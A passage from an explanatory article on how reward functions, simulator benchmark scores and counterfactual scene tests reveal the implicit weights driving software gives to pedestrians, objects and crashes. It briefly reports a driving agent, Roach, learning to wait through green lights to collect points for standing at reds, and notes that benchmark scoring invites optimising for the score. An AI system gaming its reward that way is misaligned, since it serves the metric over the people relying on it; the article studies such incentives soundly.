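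Some of the same researchers then designed a reward function partly in response to Knox's criticisms, described in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). It gives up to 50 points for arriving and takes away between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. It doesn't penalise a car for running out of time, and it adds a penalty for getting dangerously close to a vehicle or obstacle. In the lightest traffic tested, cars trained with it crashed in 19.6% of runs, compared with 42.5% for a simpler version that rewarded only progress and obeying traffic rules. In the heaviest traffic, the figures were 38.8% and 61.9%.

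The driving improved a great deal, but the design still penalizes crashing very lightly compared with what it gives for arriving. The same is true of two other designs. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and takes away 50 for a collision. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, give 25 for arriving and take away 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The indifference points below assume that staying parked earns nothing and that no other terms count.

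| Reward function | Arriving | Crash | Crashes accepted per 100 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* | 100 | −50 | 200 |
| Abouelazm and colleagues, at top speed | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Li and Okhrin, vehicle | 25 | −10 | 250 |
| Li and Okhrin, pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 167 |

The table makes these designs look worse than they are because it leaves out their smaller terms, some of which discourage danger long before a crash. Li and Okhrin also train their software to keep a separate measure of risk, which treats all road users equally, below a limit. How much this protects a pedestrian depends on where they set the limit, so the collision penalties alone don't determine the implicit weight. Leaving the road also carries a 15-point penalty, so, oddly, these penalties alone give the car no reason to leave the road to spare a pedestrian.

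*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most successful recent designs, which deliberately fails even the first test. The software earns up to 100 points for completing a route. A collision or running a red light ends the run and loses the software 1 point. Crashing halfway therefore earns about 49 points, while staying parked earns 0. Only a crash in the first 1% of the route is worse than not setting off. Jaeger and colleagues explain that the penalty has to be small so that, early in training, the software isn't penalized for starting to drive.

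The reward still strongly discourages a moving car from crashing, because a car that crashes halfway also loses the 50 points it could still have earned. The approach outperformed older ones with more complicated rewards, including a popular system called Roach. Roach earned points for standing still at red lights, so it sometimes learned to wait through a green light for the next red. But the CaRL reward would always send a car out, however likely a crash was, so a company can't use it to judge whether the car is safe enough to use.

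A large penalty doesn't prove that a system is strict either. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a figure such as −3,000 for a collision, but how strict that is depends on how many points the car can earn by driving. The newest designs also don't necessarily distinguish people from objects. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores each stretch of 3.2 seconds and gives −5 if the car hits anything or strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area. Both options in case 1 score −5, and because the penalty doesn't depend on speed, braking before the impact doesn't improve the score.

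Another approach leaves the weight open during training. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026), simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. Each car receives its own penalty weight for hitting another vehicle, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the network gets that weight as an input. Anyone can then change the weight without retraining the network and watch how the driving changes, which makes the network's priorities unusually easy to inspect. The range still matters, because even at the highest weight a car loses only about 1.7 points for hitting a vehicle at 25 km/h, less than it earns by reaching seven waypoints. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that this method shifts the designers' work from tuning the reward to choosing the range of weights.

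### What simulator scores reward

Researchers usually compare driving software on public benchmarks, whose scoring rules also contain weights. These weights are used in research, not in the software of cars on the road, but developers who compete on a benchmark have a reason to produce whatever driving it scores highly.

CARLA is a widely used driving simulator with a public leaderboard. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a car's score on each route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by

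1 / (1 + sum of coefficients)

Each infraction adds its coefficient to the sum: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for another vehicle, 0.60 for a static object and 0.40 for running a red light.

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes after hitting one static object | 62.5 |
| Finishes after hitting one vehicle | 58.8 |
| Finishes after hitting one pedestrian | 50 |
| Stops at 49% without hitting anything | 49 |
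| Finishes after hitting two static objects | 45.5 |
| Finishes after running three red lights | 45.5 |

A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes therefore scores higher than one that hits nothing but stops just short of halfway, and higher than one that hits two bins and finishes. Collisions alone never reduce the score to zero, so a car that hits nine pedestrians and finishes gets 10 points, while one that stays parked gets none.

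The first collision also carries the largest penalty. A car that finishes its route loses 50 points for hitting one pedestrian, but only about 17 more for hitting a second. Under the older rules in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, hitting each pedestrian halved the score, so the second collision took off 25 points. The newer formula therefore provides less incentive to avoid hitting a second person after the first.

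In case 1, a car that maximised the score would hit the bin, because the score doesn't include the speed of impact. But if a developer used the coefficients as weights in the running example's formula, where speed matters, the car would hit the pedestrian. It would swerve only if a pedestrian counted for more than 1.96 static objects, and the coefficients make that ratio only 1.67.

NAVSIM, another benchmark, uses recordings of real traffic to score a car's plan for the next four seconds. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* that a plan scores 0 if it causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, while a collision with a static object halves the score. The rest of the score is a weighted average of keeping clear of near-collisions (weight 5), making progress (5) and comfort (2). The rules therefore penalize hitting a road user more than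 hitting an object, but the penalty is the same whether the collision dents a car or injures a pedestrian.

NAVSIM's scoring passes the first Knox test. A car that stays still with nothing about to hit it gets no marks for progress and full marks for the rest, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58, which is higher than the score for a collision. The indifference point is still very lenient. A planner that drove perfectly in 58% of scenes and hit a pedestrian in the other 42% would average the same as one that never moved.

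Leaving the drivable area also scores 0. That area includes lanes, junctions and parking areas, so a road shoulder may not count. If it doesn't, swerving into the bin in case 1 scores 0, the same as hitting the pedestrian. Penalizing cars for leaving the road is reasonable in ordinary driving, but here the rule would give no credit for the only option that spares the pedestrian.

### Where a trained network gets its priorities

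An end-to-end system may have no formula to test, so its priorities have to come from its training or from software that checks its output.

Recorded driving is the usual starting point. A company that throws out every abrupt swerve because it looks like bad driving may teach the network never to swerve, even round a pedestrian. More recordings don't always help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports on software that learned mainly by driving among copies of itself. After training on 100 maps, it caused collisions in 28.9% of tests in one kind of simulated traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 16.8%, but adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. A greater variety of maps helped much more than human driving did. Training on 50,000 maps, without any human driving, brought the rate down to 3.8%.

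Human driving can also influence the software through rewards. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a model of how people drive to supply part of the reward while the software practises. This is meant to keep the software's driving predictable to people. If the recorded drivers passed too close to cyclists, the software would presumably be rewarded for doing the same.

Developers can also fit a reward to people's judgments about which of two drives is better. These raters influence the weights without seeing any numbers. Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to confirm that such a reward is right, because nobody knows the correct one to compare it with. Their two tests still work on it and would at least show whether a crash scores higher than staying parked.

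The last influence is any software that selects or vetoes what the network proposes. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds a separate model that estimates the value of each possible action, then picks an action with a high estimate. In the dangerous scenes the paper illustrates, systems without this model usually crashed or left the road. But if the software rejects every trajectory that leaves the road, the car in case 1 will hit the pedestrian, whatever its network has learned about pedestrians and bins.

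### Scenes that differ in one thing

Many things influence a network's plans, so the most direct way to find its priorities is to change one thing in a scene and see whether the planned path changes. Yang, Huang and colleagues did this with six publicly released driving models in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). They took real street images with a pedestrian near the car's path, made copies with the pedestrian painted out, and compared each model's plans for the two versions. A separate detector found the pedestrian in all the originals but in only 8.5% of the edited copies.

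The recorded car was often standing still, so the researchers also ran the models with the car's input speed set to 4 or 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the path a model planned with the pedestrian removed from the images would have come within a metre of where the pedestrian went next. With the pedestrian left in, the model's path gained at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of those cases, or 1.9%. Making the images look like night changed the plans more than removing the pedestrian did.

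Some models kept clear of pedestrians for reasons unrelated to the pedestrians. DiffusionDrive seldom reached one because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had. A collision count would make it look careful, but it could lose that safety if further training lengthened its plans. SimLingo, which had learned in a simulator, moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. NAVSIM's overall ranking was a poor guide to how models behaved near pedestrians. The model that ranked first across all the Singapore scenes ranked fifth in those with a pedestrian nearby.

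These results are worrying, but they don't prove that the models give pedestrians almost no weight. The tests used research models rather than robotaxis, and each model made one plan from an edited recording. A car on the road revises its plan many times a second, so it might brake a moment later. A model may also fail to respond to a pedestrian because it hasn't detected them.

Removing objects one at a time can also hide their effects. Suppose two pedestrians are crossing in front of a car and either one alone would make it stop. If a tester removes either one, the car still stops for the other, so neither appears to have any effect. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects one at a time, in 3,062 pairs of images, and ranks them by how far the planned path shifts. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids the problem by starting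 with an empty scene and adding one object at a time.

A good set of pairs also includes changes that a car should ignore. The simulated scenarios in *Fail2Drive* (2026) include a crowd standing on the pavement and an advertisement with a picture of a walking child. In others, a real pedestrian crosses while the car passes a construction site. A car that brakes for the real pedestrian but not for the advertisement is responding to the right thing.

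None of these tests makes a car choose between two collisions, but a tester could extend the method to do so. In a simulator, put a pedestrian in the lane and a bin on the shoulder, and keep the impact in the lane at 25 km/h. Then raise the speed at which the swerving car would hit the bin. If the car swerves for impacts of up to 50 km/h but no faster, its implicit ratio under the running example's formula is

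(50 / 25)² = 4

so it treats a pedestrian as four bins. Repeating the test with a dog or a parked car in place of the bin would fill in more of the ranking.

A network trained on few crashes may switch its choice back and forth as the speed rises, in which case no single weight describes it. The ratio would also combine the severity the system assigns to a collision with the probability it assigns to the pedestrian being there. The pedestrian's safety depends on the combination, but an engineer who wanted to fix the system would have to find out which part was wrong.

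### What crash records can reveal

Real crashes are good evidence of overall safety because they involve the actual cars and no simulator. But even a crash rate as low as Waymo's doesn't show what the cars would do if they had to hit something.

The usual measures also hide differences in severity. Knox and colleagues describe how California required companies to report every collision, which lets people calculate miles per collision. That figure counts minor and fatal collisions alike. Miles per death isolates the fatal ones, but deaths are rare, and the measure leaves out all nonfatal injuries.

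Weights are nearly impossible to infer from crashes because the cases that would reveal them are so rare. If Waymo's fleet met case 1 once every 100 million miles, the rate assumed earlier, it would have met it about twice in its 200 million miles. If both cars hit the bin, that would show that a pedestrian counted for more than 1.96 bins, but the weight could be 2 or 2,000. Templeton guesses that choices between two lives are a thousand times rarer.

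Breaking the crashes down by road user is of limited help. The driverless fleet in the earlier example had 32 crashes. If cyclists had benefited as much as everyone else, about 6 of those would involve cyclists, but chance alone could put the number anywhere from about 2 to 11. The counts also depend on where the cars drive. A fleet that moved from city streets to freeways would hit fewer pedestrians even if its weights stayed the same.

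A single collision is just as hard to interpret. When a Waymo car struck a child in January 2026, the collision alone could not show whether the software had given the child too little weight, detected the child too late or had no better path. If a robotaxi runs over a dog on an empty street, poor detection is a likely explanation, but if a cyclist was riding alongside, hitting the dog may have been the right choice. Hitting a bin could even be a sign of good weights, if the car swerved into it to avoid a person.

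To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know which other paths the car considered and what it expected to hit on each. Federal investigators could study how Uber's software worked, and so discovered its rule against braking merely to soften an impact. Waymo's cars gave a utility pole a low damage score, which the public knows only because the company disclosed it in a recall report.

Researchers can learn more from ordinary driving than from crashes, because there is so much more of it. In the earlier example, a driverless car passes between a cyclist and another car and leaves the cyclist more room. A fleet would need something like 100 million such passes before its collisions clearly showed that preference. The gaps would show it within a few hundred passes, if researchers had a reasonable model of how risk falls with distance. They could measure the gaps with a roadside camera.
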